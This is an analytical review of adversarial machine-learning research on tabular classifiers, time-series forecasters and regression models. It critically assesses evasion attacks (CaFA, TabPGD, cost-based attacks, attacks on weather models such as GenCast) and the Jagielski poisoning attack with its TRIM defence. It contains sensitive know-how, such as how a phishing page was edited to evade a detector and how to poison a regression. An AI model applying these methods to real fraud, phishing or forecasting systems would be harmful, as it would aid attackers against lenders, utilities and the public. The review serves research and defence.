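The system CaFA looks for denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all be true of the same pair of rows. One such constraint might rule out two loans with the same rate and term where the smaller loan has the larger payment. Suppose the data include a $9,500 loan at 12 per cent over 36 months, with a payment of $315.54. The altered row, with an amount of $9,000 and a payment of $332.14, breaks the constraint. CaFA can therefore catch the error without knowing the payment formula.

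The mining program allows a violation rate of up to 1 per cent for each constraint, so that a few faulty records don't rule out a useful constraint. As a result, the rules reject some genuine rows and accept some impossible ones. On a dataset of bank customers, the 5,000 constraints the researchers chose accepted 88.3 per cent of genuine rows and caught 75.1 per cent of rows they had deliberately made impossible. An older method produced 51,000 constraints that accepted almost every genuine row but caught only 7.9 per cent of the impossible ones.

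The attack has three parts. The first, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to tables. It scales each step to the column's range, rounds values in whole-number columns and picks one valid category for each categorical column. No numerical value may change by more than a thirtieth of its column's range. For loans between $1,000 and $40,000, that limit would be $1,300.

Next, CaFA reduces the number of columns it changes. After each successful run, it multiplies each column's change by its gradient to estimate how much that column contributed. It freezes the least useful column at its original value and runs TabPGD again, until the attack stops working or reaches a set number of repeats. If the row still breaks a mined constraint, a logic solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. The solver changes as few columns as possible, since each further change might undo the misclassification.

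Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how often the final row both fooled a network and satisfied the constraints. Against a standard neural network, the full CaFA attack succeeded on 58.5 per cent of rows in the phishing data, 27.3 per cent in the bank data and 32.4 per cent in census data used to predict income. MOEVA succeeded on 43.5, 8.8 and 20.5 per cent, respectively. CaFA's successful attacks changed about three of the 10 phishing columns, four of the 11 bank columns and three of the 13 census columns. Freezing columns lowered CaFA's success rate on the phishing data from 67.0 to 58.5 per cent.

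These rates depend heavily on the choice of rules. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78 per cent of the time with a small, weak set of rules and about 30 per cent of the time with a much better set. A success rate for "feasible" attacks therefore means little without knowing how well the rules describe real records.

Researchers also disagree about whether constraints protect models. In an earlier study, Sheatsley and colleagues applied the older type of constraint to the phishing data, reported attack success rates no higher than 60.0 per cent, and concluded that constraints made models more robust. CaFA reached 87.6 per cent with constraints of that type. Part of the apparent protection seems to have come from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

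Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages that their network had detected. They edited each page by hand to match its altered row in the table. Up to about 55 per cent of the pages evaded detection. For one page, they had to lengthen the web address by one character, remove one digit from it and add a command that can send the page's data by email. They put the command in a part of the code that never runs, and the page looked and worked exactly as before.

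The mined constraints didn't help in this test, because the mining had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link on a page. A version of the attack that simply changed few columns did as well without the constraints. The test covered only eleven pages, but it suggests that an attacker who changes fewer columns is less likely to break the relations between them, since the original row already satisfies them all, including the ones nobody has written down.

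### Expense and gain in place of distance

CAA and CaFA still limit attackers by how far they can change the numbers. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue that this is the wrong limit for tables. Their example is a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Under the rules used for images, a researcher has to decide whether changing $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing an Android phone to an iPhone is. Neither question matters to a fraudster, who would gladly turn a $200 fraud into a $2,000 one if the detector missed it.

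Some research on tabular data limits the attacker by the cost of a change instead of its distance. The cost is written c(x, x′), where x is the original row and x′ the altered one, and the attacker considers any feasible change within a budget. Costs can be in dollars, can differ between raising and lowering a value, and can add up across columns. Dalvi and colleagues used a similar idea in 2004, when they limited their spammer by lost sales. Research on images later made distance the usual measure.

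Cost alone treats every successful attack as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore add the gain, g(x′), which is what the attacker earns if the altered row gets through, and define the attack's utility as

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. Suppose evading the detector requires a different phone that costs $150, and the fraudster wants to clear at least $100. The fraudster would drop a $200 fraud, which would leave $50, but go ahead with a $2,000 fraud, which would leave $1,850. If the gain for a given row is fixed, the condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g − τ, so the attacker's spending limit rises with the value of the target. A defender who assumes the same budget for every attack may protect against small frauds but remain exposed to large ones.

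Kireev and colleagues find such attacks by treating each possible row as a point and each allowed change as a link between two points, with a cost attached. A search program explores the most promising changes first and stops when it finds a row that the model misclassifies and that the attacker can reach at an acceptable cost. The program needs the model's scores but not its parameters.

A defender rarely knows exactly what an attack costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands attackers with low costs will also withstand those with higher costs. That is correct, but a very low estimate may force the defender to protect against attacks that nobody could afford to mount.

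A deeper disagreement is whether a change that alters the correct answer still counts as an attack. For tables, Kireev and colleagues drop the usual requirement that the correct answer stay the same, because a feasible and affordable attack that achieves its goal is a threat whatever the true label. This works well for fraud but less well for credit. An applicant can raise their score by hiding debt, which misleads the lender, or by paying it off, which makes them a safer borrower. The two may produce identical rows, and neither distance nor cost distinguishes them, so a lender would have to check something outside the table.

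### Models without a useful gradient

Ensembles of decision trees have long been a standard choice for tables. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a row and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Consider a credit scorer with two trees, which refuses anyone whose total is above 0.5:

- The first gives 0.6 if card debt is above $8,000, and −0.2 otherwise.
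- The second gives −0.3 if there are no missed payments. If there are some, it gives 0.1 for an income above $40,000 and 0.5 for a lower one.

An applicant with $9,500 of card debt, two missed payments and an income of $38,000 scores 1.1. Reducing the debt or raising the income by $100 doesn't change the score. It changes only when an entry crosses a threshold, so the gradient here is zero and gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. Raising the income above $40,000 lowers the score to 0.7, which is still too high for approval, but reducing the debt to $8,000 lowers it to 0.3 and gets the loan approved.

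Search methods handle this easily because they only try rows and look at the results. MOEVA works on tree ensembles as well as neural networks. Its main weakness here is that many of its candidates will get exactly the same score as the original row, so the search has little information about which changes to try next.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can do better with integer programming, which finds the best solution when some of the choices are all-or-nothing. Each threshold gets a variable that is 1 if the row is above it and 0 if not, and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the row ends there and 0 if not. The constraints are that each tree has exactly one active leaf, that the leaf matches the threshold variables on the path to it, and that the threshold variables are consistent with one another, so a debt can't be both above $9,000 and below $8,000. The solver then finds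 the smallest changes to the row that keep the total at or below 0.5.

In the example, if the attacker can change only debt and income and wants to move the fewest dollars, the best solution is to lower the debt by $1,500. The same program can include simple relations between columns. With a fixed rate and term, for instance, the payment is the loan amount multiplied by 0.0332. When the solver finishes, it gives either the smallest change that works or a proof that none exists. But the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so for large ensembles an attacker may have to use a search without that guarantee.

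A third option is to build the attack against a substitute neural network, which does have useful gradients, and then transfer it to the tree model. This works when the two models have learned similar boundaries between good and bad rows. However, the tree's sharp thresholds may not match the network's smooth curve, so a change that barely fools the network may not fool the tree. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 15 of the 53 studies tested whether their attacks transferred.

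The figures for CAA and CaFA come only from neural networks. The five networks in the CAA tests performed about as well on ordinary data as XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, but that is not evidence of how well XGBoost would resist the attack.

### Who could carry out these attacks?

Much of the research ignores at least one of the constraints that a realistic row must satisfy. Of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 33 considered mutability constraints, 38 structural constraints and 28 relations between columns. Only 13 considered all three. Three of the review's authors also worked on CAA, an attack designed to respect all three kinds of constraint, so they have an interest in the standard they apply. Still, if an attack ignores relations between columns, a high success rate may be a poor guide to what a fraudster could submit.

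How much an attacker controls varies widely between applications. A phisher writes both the page and its address and can change almost anything about them, though not the page's search ranking. Under the rules for the CTU data, a botnet operator can change only 432 of the 756 columns and can't reduce the number of connections. With the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 columns as under the lender's control. An applicant can ask for a smaller loan or give a different purpose for it, but can't edit the lender's records. With the intensive-care data, it's hard to think of anyone with both the access and a reason to disguise a dying patient as one likely to survive, so those results are better read as a test of how fragile the models are.

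Attackers also need information about the model. CAPGD and TabPGD require its parameters, which an outsider would have to steal or approximate with a substitute model. MOEVA needs about 10,000 queries, which a loan applicant could not make. The number of queries is less of an obstacle if attackers can run a copy of the detector on their own computer, as with some security software. A row that gets past the model may still have to pass a manual check, and Simonetto and colleagues mention earlier work with a major bank which showed that such checks could stop some attacks.

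Evasion happens outside the laboratory. Simonetto and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI security incidents for real cases, and spammers were doing it two decades earlier. But attackers can evade a model without calculating anything, as the early spammers did, and a fraudster can split a large payment into several small ones on a hunch. Research on tables also rarely connects its results to actual losses. All 53 studies in the review report how well their attacks fooled a model, but Dyrmishi and colleagues single out only one, on credit scoring, for measuring how much money the bank would lose. This evidence doesn't establish that fraudsters compute perturbations, and the success rates above are not estimates of how often real systems fail.

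Anyone can lengthen a phishing page's web address by one character, but few people would guess that doing this, removing one digit and adding an unused email command would together be enough. A computed attack could find such a combination. A phisher may not need it, though, because they can cheaply publish another version of the page and try again. Calculation is more useful when each failed attempt does the attacker more harm, as it does for a loan applicant. But outsiders will usually find a lender's model hard to copy, or to query often enough to calculate an attack.

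## How can an attacker steer a time-series forecast?

Someone who tampers with a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can't immediately check whether the new forecast is wrong, because nobody knows tomorrow's demand yet. A phisher who alters a page can check right away, because the page is still a phishing page and the detector either flags it or doesn't. The forecast is also a curve with no threshold to cross, so the attacker has to decide which errors are worth causing. A power trader, for example, might want the evening peak understated and not care about the rest of the day.

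Neighbouring values in a series also depend on each other, and a forecaster relies on that dependence, so one false reading can affect many predictions. Suppose a simple model takes the latest hourly load on a grid and adds 40 per cent of the last hour's change:

forecast = latest + 0.4 × (latest − previous)

Suppose forecasting software predicts an electricity load of 514 megawatts (MW) for the next hour after hourly readings of 500 and 510. If an attacker adds 5 MW to the latest reading, the load appears to be rising faster, and the forecast increases by 7 MW to 521. To predict further ahead, the software treats each forecast as a reading (autoregressive forecasting). The one altered reading therefore also raises the forecast for the second hour by 7.8 MW and for the third by 8.1.

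### The objective and the budget

A researcher testing old data can look up what happened next and push the forecast away from it. A real attacker needs a substitute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use the forecast that the model makes from the unaltered readings, and write the attacker's problem as

maximise σ · L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the forecaster, x the recent readings, δ the changes to them, and L a measure of the distance between two curves, such as the mean squared error. In an untargeted attack, σ is +1 and y is the clean forecast f(x), so the attacker pushes the new forecast as far from the clean one as possible. In a targeted attack, σ is −1 and y is the curve the attacker wants.

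The substitute is imperfect, because if the load in the example turns out to be 521 MW, the attacker has corrected the forecast. The substitute also creates a small problem for gradient methods. Until the attacker changes the series, the forecast is compared with itself, so the squared error is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero too. The attacker has to start from a slightly altered series to get a direction to follow.

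For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues build the wanted curve by transforming the clean forecast. At step τ, the target is

y(τ) = a · f(τ) + c(τ)

When c is zero, setting a to 2 doubles the forecast, 0.5 halves it and −1 flips it upside down. When a is 1, increasing c steadily with τ makes the forecast drift. A local offset adds to the forecast at only a few chosen steps. The attacker doesn't need to know the future to make these changes, and can choose a drift gentle enough that a person looking at the chart might accept it.

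The attacker's budget allows changes to at most a share r of the readings in the input window, each by at most ε times the variance of the series. With 128 readings and r at 0.25, the attacker can change 32, by default the latest ones. Tying the limit to the variance is meant to make it comparable across calm and volatile series, but variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement. A load with a standard deviation of 50 MW has a variance of 2,500, so an ε of 0.25 would allow changes of up to 625 MW. If the same load were expressed in gigawatts, the limit would be 0.6 MW. The rule makes sense if the software first rescales each series to a variance of 1, but an ε of 1 then lets the attacker move a reading by a full standard deviation, which is not a small change.

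### Six foundation models under attack

Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on many datasets so that it can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of these models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tables. The eight public datasets they used covered road traffic in Seattle, computer operations, electricity consumption, electrical transformers, retail sales, weather in Jena, solar power and births in the United States. Each model received 128 readings and predicted between 8 and 48 steps ahead.

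The white-box attack used projected gradient descent for 300 rounds and worked on only four models. It did not work on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they sort values into bins before processing them, much as a language model receives text as tokens, and the binning blocks the gradient.

One of the two black-box attacks, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient by nudging one reading up and then down and comparing the two forecasts. A full estimate for 128 readings takes 256 queries, so the limit of 500 queries allowed fewer than two full estimates, which may be why this attack was the weakest. The other attack, SimBA, picks a pattern at random and adds it to the series. If that doesn't help, it subtracts the pattern instead, and if that doesn't help either, it picks another. The patterns can be single readings, smooth waves or wavelets, and SimBA worked best with wavelets, which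 are short bursts confined to part of the series.

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues score each attack by dividing the increase in a model's error by its error before the attack. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the error doubled. In their published algorithm, the reference for untargeted attacks is the clean forecast, which would make the starting error zero. The scores make sense only if errors are measured against the values later recorded. The table gives each model's average score over the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest dataset scores in brackets. Each dataset's score is an average over 16 budgets, with r and ε each ranging from 0.25 to 1.

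| Model | White-box (projected gradient descent) | Black-box (SimBA) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |

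The largest increase in error, to about 50 times the normal level, came from TimesFM on the solar data. The other three models in the white-box test had far smaller increases. Such a large error may also be of little use to an attacker. TimesFM's clean forecasts of solar power miss by about 36 per cent of the average output, so an error 50 times larger would be about 18 times the average output, and any operator would discard the forecast. The scores are also averaged over perturbation budgets of up to one standard deviation per reading, so they don't support the paper's claim that "even minimal perturbations" are enough.

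Targeted attacks are more worrying because they aim for a believable curve. They are scored by how much of the gap between the clean forecast and the target they close. For scaling, flipping and drift, white-box attacks closed 58 to 80 per cent of the gap on TimesFM and 32 to 64 per cent on Moirai. Black-box attacks closed 42 to 63 per cent on TimesFM, 37 to 69 per cent on TabPFN-TS and 38 to 60 per cent on TimeMoE. Forecasts from Chronos and UniTS barely moved in the black-box tests, and sometimes moved away from the target. Larger budgets stopped helping beyond a certain point and could make the forecast overshoot.

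Local offsets were much harder to produce. White-box attacks closed 27 to 47 per cent of the gap between the forecast and the target on TimesFM and at most 19 per cent on Moirai. On TimeMoE and UniTS, they left the forecast several times further from the target than before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models smooth over local context, so an attacker can't easily move one stretch of the forecast without disturbing the rest. That may be right, but changing nothing would have left the gap as it was, so attacks that widened it this much must be partly a failure of the search. A better search might do more damage.

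#### Which readings matter most

Zhang and colleagues also used gradients to find the 25 most influential readings in each window, which clustered just before the forecast begins. The simple load model behaves similarly: changing the latest reading by 5 MW moves the next forecast by 7 MW, but changing the previous reading by the same amount moves it by only 2 MW. This helps an attacker who controls a live sensor but can't reach the stored history. Moirai was also sensitive at particular positions across datasets, perhaps because it splits the series into patches before processing it.

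Longer windows improved accuracy on clean data but made attacks more damaging. When the attacker could change half the readings in a window, lengthening the window from 128 readings to 512 raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. The comparison is a little unfair to long windows because the attacker could change 256 readings instead of 64. An attacker with a single compromised sensor might gain much less from a longer window.

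#### What might make a forecaster robust

TimeMoE contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. Zhang and colleagues think this sparse structure disrupts the gradient and so protects against white-box attacks. But the black-box attack did more than twice as much damage to TimeMoE as the white-box one. Someone with full access to a model can also run the black-box attack, so the limited damage from the white-box attack is at least as much a sign of a weak attack as of a robust model.

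UniTS is a better candidate because it held up fairly well against both gradient-based and black-box attacks. Zhang and colleagues credit its stability to pretraining on several kinds of task. They didn't test this by training the same model with and without the extra tasks, and the six models differ in many other ways. Chronos also did well, but only against black-box attacks. Larger models were generally easier to attack with gradients, except for TimesFM, but size made no consistent difference in the black-box tests.

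Another result suggests that gradient attacks can understate the danger. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), which studies a different family of forecasters, reports that model-free attacks caused at least 33 per cent more error than projected gradient descent with a small step size. But the small step size may have made the gradient attack less effective.

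Resistance to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of resistance to another. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on series with structural faults, such as broken links between channels that normally move together. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the more accurate on clean data, with mean squared errors between 0.5 and 0.7. Under faults, their average errors rose above 150, the three highest of the forecasters tested, even though the faults were not optimised to mislead a model. Chronos did about as badly as TimesFM, although it had looked fairly robust under SimBA.

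### Shaping the change by frequency

Gradient-sign attacks push each reading up or down separately, which can leave a jagged series. A Fourier transform offers another way to describe the same data, as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry the trend and the daily cycle, and fast ones carry abrupt changes and jitter. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, use both descriptions to design the attack:

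loss = α · (frequency loss) + (1 − α) · (time loss)

The time loss adds the size of the change to the series to the squared distance between the forecast and the target. The frequency loss compares the frequencies in the altered series with those in the original, and the frequencies in the forecast with those in the target. The attacker searches for the altered series with the lowest combined loss, so the method favours changes that preserve the frequencies of the original series while bringing those of the forecast closer to the target's.

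Feng and colleagues tested this on two forecasters, PatchTST (a transformer, the type of network behind most language models) and DLinear (a linear model). On weather data, the attack reduced the average distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target from 0.216 to 0.086, while projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.125. Most of the improvement over projected gradient descent came from using a different optimiser, since the same attack without the frequency loss reached 0.093.

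The target was the true future values raised by 10 per cent, which no real attacker could know. The results are also hard to interpret because the target is so close to the truth that some of the gain may come from correcting the model's ordinary mistakes. When the goal was only to increase the error, the frequency method beat projected gradient descent on one dataset and lost to it on the other, although the paper reports that it won on both. The results are reasonable evidence that an attacker can hide changes in the frequency components of a series, but weaker evidence that doing so causes larger errors.

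### One measurement, many windows

Most of these tests treat each input window as a separate problem. In practice, a forecaster makes a new prediction every hour, and its window moves forward by one reading each time. A single measurement therefore appears in many successive windows, and the attacker can give it only one false value across all of them.

The simple load model shows the conflict. Suppose the attacker wants high forecasts and can change any reading by up to 5 MW. At 4 pm, the best plan is to raise the 4 pm reading and lower the 3 pm one, which lifts the forecast by 9 MW. At 5 pm, the 4 pm reading has become the previous one and the attacker would like it lowered, but the database already holds the raised value. The best sustainable plan is to raise every reading by 5, which lifts each forecast by only 5. (An attacker who wants errors in either direction could alternate between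 +5 and −5 and keep the full 9, at the price of a conspicuous zigzag.)

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, build this restriction into the attack. Instead of a list of changes for each window, they keep one list for the whole series, and update it like this:

1. Cut the altered series into windows and compute the gradient of the forecasting error for each.
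2. For each hour, add up the gradients from every window that contains it. With windows of 96 readings, that can be 96 gradients.
3. Move the hour's value in the direction of the total, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds 10 per cent of the original reading.

After ten rounds, the attack had raised the mean squared error of four forecasters by an average of 10.9 per cent on electrical transformer data, 25.7 per cent on electricity consumption and 9.5 per cent on road traffic. The best of eight older attacks raised it by 6.4, 8.4 and 3.1 per cent, but Su and colleagues had made those attacks consistent by randomly picking one of their conflicting changes for each hour, a crude fix. Much of the electricity average also comes from one model, iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6 per cent. When the attacker built the changes on one forecaster and used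 them against the others, the increases fell to 6.5, 8.0 and 2.1 per cent.

These effects are far smaller than the fiftyfold errors of TimesFM, but the models, data and budgets all differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to the window restriction. Figures of this kind are still the relevant ones for an operator who wants to know what a tampered data feed would do over a month, because they describe an attack that could exist in a single database.

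Even these attackers need future data that they wouldn't have during a live attack. To choose the change for one hour, the method uses every later window that contains that hour and scores each window's forecast against the measurements from the following 96 hours. On the hourly transformer data, that requires measurements from up to 191 hours ahead, nearly eight days. The results therefore show how much damage a consistent set of changes could do if the attacker had the whole record in advance. A live attacker could substitute the model's own forecasts for the missing data, probably with less success.

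Waiting for several overlapping windows of data to agree would give a system little protection against an attack whose errors persist from one window to the next. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports such attacks on a network at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that classifies beam-monitor readings as a crystal rotates. The network doesn't forecast, but it reads a sliding window as forecasters do.

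### Choosing when to attack

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies a real-time attacker who has white-box access but sees only a recent stretch of data and wants to interfere as rarely as possible. The forecaster predicts household electricity use one step ahead and gives a range around each prediction. The attacker alters the input only when the current range is in roughly the widest tenth of recent ranges, using a gradient method such as the fast gradient sign method. Because this threshold moves with recent history, the attacker interferes about as often in quiet periods as in busy ones.

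The paper's abstract reports that attacking fewer than 10 per cent of steps increased prediction error by up to 2.42 times. This figure is relative to an attack that ignores timing, not to clean forecasts, and it includes the selective attack's error only on the steps attacked. On one of the two datasets, for example, the root mean squared error on attacked steps was 0.280 with selective timing and 0.129 without it.

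Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign that the forecaster is confident, but a wide range normally means that the model's predictions are uncertain. If so, the attack targets the moments when demand is hardest to predict, often around peaks, and the forecasts might have been poor at those moments anyway. Without knowing the error on the same steps without an attack, we can't tell how much of the gap the attacker caused. Saving attacks for the moments that matter is still sensible, since a wrong forecast at peak demand can cost a utility far more than one at 3 am.

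### False storms in a weather forecast

Weather forecasting is a more consequential target, and much of its data comes from outside the organisation that makes the forecast. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model they describe as the best available at the time. GenCast represents the atmosphere as a grid of points covering the globe, each with values such as temperature, wind and pressure. It predicts the next state of the grid from the two latest ones, starting with random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It feeds the prediction back in to forecast further ahead, and repeats the whole process with different noise to get a range of possible outcomes.

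This means the gradient takes a great deal of computation, because it has to pass back through every noise-removal step of every prediction. Imgrund and colleagues approximate the process with a few steps that span high and low noise levels. They also let the attacker specify a region and a goal. To make the model forecast a false storm over London, for example, the attacker selects the grid points between 51 and 52 degrees north and within one degree of the Greenwich meridian, and maximises the lowest wind speed among them, so that the whole area gets strong wind.

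To resemble measurement error, the changes to each variable must average zero and stay within the spread that forecasters already expect from noisy instruments. The attack changed less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which is less than a single polar-orbiting satellite contributes, and produced false forecasts of hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain in many places. It could also hide real events. With altered data from 2005, the forecast showed Hurricane Katrina missing New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, a detector caught fewer than 3.1 per cent of the altered inputs.

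White-box access is often an unrealistic assumption for a bank's credit model, but it is plausible for weather models because developers publish most of the leading ones. Controlling the input data is harder. The attack edits the finished grid, which weather services produce by blending satellite readings with data from balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations, and with their own previous forecast. A satellite operator controls only some of the raw readings, and would have to work out which false readings would produce the intended changes to the grid after blending. Imgrund and colleagues allow for this by restricting how much the attacker can change, but they don't test the attack by altering raw satellite readings. Several governments, some of them rivals, operate nearly a hundred weather satellites, and Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather services should delay large-scale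 use of such models unless they can fully trust their data. That is a strong demand to base on a simulated attack, and it would be easier to assess if someone repeated the experiment with raw observations and the blending step included.

### Two manipulations without access to a model

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones, all running Google Maps, along nearly empty streets. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the speed of phones on the road. On the map, the streets turned from green to red, the colour for heavy congestion. Google did not dispute the demonstration.

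Weckert had no gradient, no copy of the model and no access to Google's database. Each phone really was moving at walking pace, so he falsified no measurements. The error was to infer that 99 slow phones meant a street full of slow cars. A limit on how far each reading may stray from its true value would therefore not have constrained him. However, the map showed an estimate of present traffic, so the stunt doesn't demonstrate control over a forecast of later traffic. It also doesn't show that drivers changed their routes in response, and it required a cart of phones in the street he wanted to turn red on the map.

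In 2011, the American commodities trader Michael Coscia used software that placed a small order he wanted to fill, for instance to sell slightly above the current price, and then placed much larger orders to buy. Other traders, many using automated systems, watch the list of waiting orders to predict the price, and the large orders suggested strong demand. When the price rose and the small order was filled, the software cancelled the large ones, usually within a fraction of a second, and did the same in the other direction. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly three months. A federal jury in Chicago convicted him of fraud and spoofing in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

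The case shows that people will plant misleading signals in a time series for profit, and that they can do so through the same channel as everyone else. Coscia's limit was financial, as in the cost-based attacks on tables, because someone might have traded against his large orders before he could cancel them, and he would have had to honour the deal. But he relied on a general expectation about how traders respond to apparent demand, and didn't need to calculate a perturbation for a particular model. The jury had to decide whether he meant to cancel the orders when he placed them, not what anyone's software had predicted, so the conviction doesn't establish that he fooled a trained forecasting model.

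## What changes when the attacker reaches the training data?

An attacker who gets false records into the training data only has to do it once, because the error stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean data. By contrast, Weckert had to be in the street with his cart, and Coscia had to place new orders for every trade.

### How one record tilts a line

Suppose a lender estimates house prices from floor area. Its training data contains five sales, of homes measuring 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 square metres, at $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000 respectively. Least-squares linear regression fits the line that minimises the sum of squared residuals, which are the gaps between the recorded prices and the line. Here the line passes through all five points and rises by $2,000 per square metre.

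Now an attacker adds a sixth sale, a home of 250 square metres for $100,000. Both values already occur in the data. The new line is

price = $100,000 + $1,000 × area

A single record has halved the model's price per square metre. The model now predicts $350,000 for the largest home, which is $150,000 too low, and $150,000 for the smallest, which is $50,000 too high.

The damage depends on where the false record sits. If the attacker had reported a 150-square-metre home at $100,000, the slope would have stayed at $2,000 and every estimate would have dropped by about $33,000. A record at the end of the range tilts the line. Squaring the residuals makes this worse, because a residual twice as large counts four times as much, so the line moves a long way to reduce a single large error.

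### Choosing the worst records

With dozens of columns, an attacker can't find the most damaging records by eye. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, wrote the problem as one optimisation inside another:

maximise W(θ*) over P, where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poison records, and θ are the model's weights and constant. In the inner problem, the developer fits the model to all the records by minimising the training loss L. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to maximise the fitted model's error W on clean data.

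An evasion attacker works against a fixed model. Here every change to a poison record also changes the model, so the attacker has to know how the fit will respond. For linear regression there is an exact answer. At the fitted parameters, the gradient of the training loss is zero. It must also be zero at the new parameters after a small change to a poison record, and solving that condition tells the attacker how fast each weight moves. The attack then goes like this:

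1. Copy some random training records and move each one's response (the value to be predicted) to the opposite end of its range, so that an expensive house becomes a very cheap one.
2. Fit the model to the clean and poisoned records together.
3. Take each poison record in turn, move its values in the direction that increases W, keep them within their ranges, and refit.
4. Repeat until W stops rising.

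Earlier poisoning attacks on classifiers fixed the false label at the start and adjusted only the inputs. In a regression the response is a number, so the attacker can adjust it too. Jagielski and colleagues call theirs the first systematic study of poisoning for linear regression. They also cite a 2016 paper by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford on poisoning autoregressive forecasters, which are closely related to linear regression models.

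The attack was tested on three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 5,700 patients, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and 1,460 house sales. Poisoned data made up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training set. The main targets were ridge regression and LASSO, two kinds of linear regression that penalise large weights. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

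The effect varied widely between datasets. At a 20 per cent poisoning rate, LASSO's error on the house data reached 0.369 (with prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1), compared with 0.054 under an older attack adapted from classification. On the loan data, the figures were only 0.038 and 0.027. Interest rates didn't fit a linear model well, so LASSO was already making large errors before the poisoning and had less accuracy to lose.

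On the warfarin data, a poisoning rate of 20 per cent changed LASSO's predicted dose by at least 139 per cent for half the patients and by at least 359 per cent for a tenth of them. At a rate of 8 per cent, the change for half the patients was still about 75 per cent. A doctor would presumably question a dose more than four times the usual one, so smaller errors may be more dangerous.

Attackers don't need the real training data for this, since attacks built on a substitute dataset usually did about as much damage. Jagielski and colleagues also devised a much cruder attack. It draws random records with roughly the same averages and correlations as the real ones, pushes each value to the end of its range, and sets the response to whichever extreme does more damage. This took about a hundredth of a second on the loan data, compared with 160 seconds for the full attack, and in one case it did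 11 per cent more damage.

Both attacks keep each value within its range but ignore relations between columns, so ordinary feasibility checks might reject many of the poison rows. A fifth of the training set is also a lot for an outsider to supply to a bank, although it is more plausible for a model trained on crowdsourced data.

### TRIM and its limits

The defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, TRIM, exploits the fact that poison of this kind usually lies far from the line that fits everything else. It needs an estimate of the number of poison records. If there are N records in total and p of them are poison, it does the following:

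1. Pick N − p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the N − p records with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

TRIM may keep some poisoned records, but only those so close to the regression line that they do little harm. In the tests, its error stayed within 1 per cent of the clean model's for both kinds of regression on all three datasets. Older methods from robust statistics did far worse because they were designed for random errors. On the house data, Huber regression, which gives large residuals less weight than squaring does, made the poisoned ridge model's error 3.28 times larger than with no defence.

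There is also a guarantee. Let α be the number of poison records divided by the number of clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, then there is a group containing at least a share 1 − α of the clean records on which

mean squared error ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × (the clean model's training loss)

For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned records look like, which is unusual and valuable. But it doesn't cover up to a share α of the clean records, and the model could be badly wrong about those. They might well be the unusual cases, such as the largest houses.

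TRIM also may not find the best solution. With the six house sales and p = 1, five of the six possible starting sets lead to the correct line. The sixth leaves out the genuine $500,000 sale, and from there TRIM fits a line of $160,000 plus $400 per square metre. The genuine sale is $240,000 away from that line and the false one is $160,000 away, so TRIM discards the genuine sale again and stops, with a worse slope than if the lender had used no defence. Running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would solve the problem here, but no efficient method guarantees the best solution in general.

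TRIM also needs an accurate estimate of p, because it leaves in some poisoned records if the estimate is too low and throws away genuine ones if it's too high. The only proven limit on the number of rounds is the number of possible subsets, which is enormous for a real dataset. In the tests, a few dozen rounds were enough.

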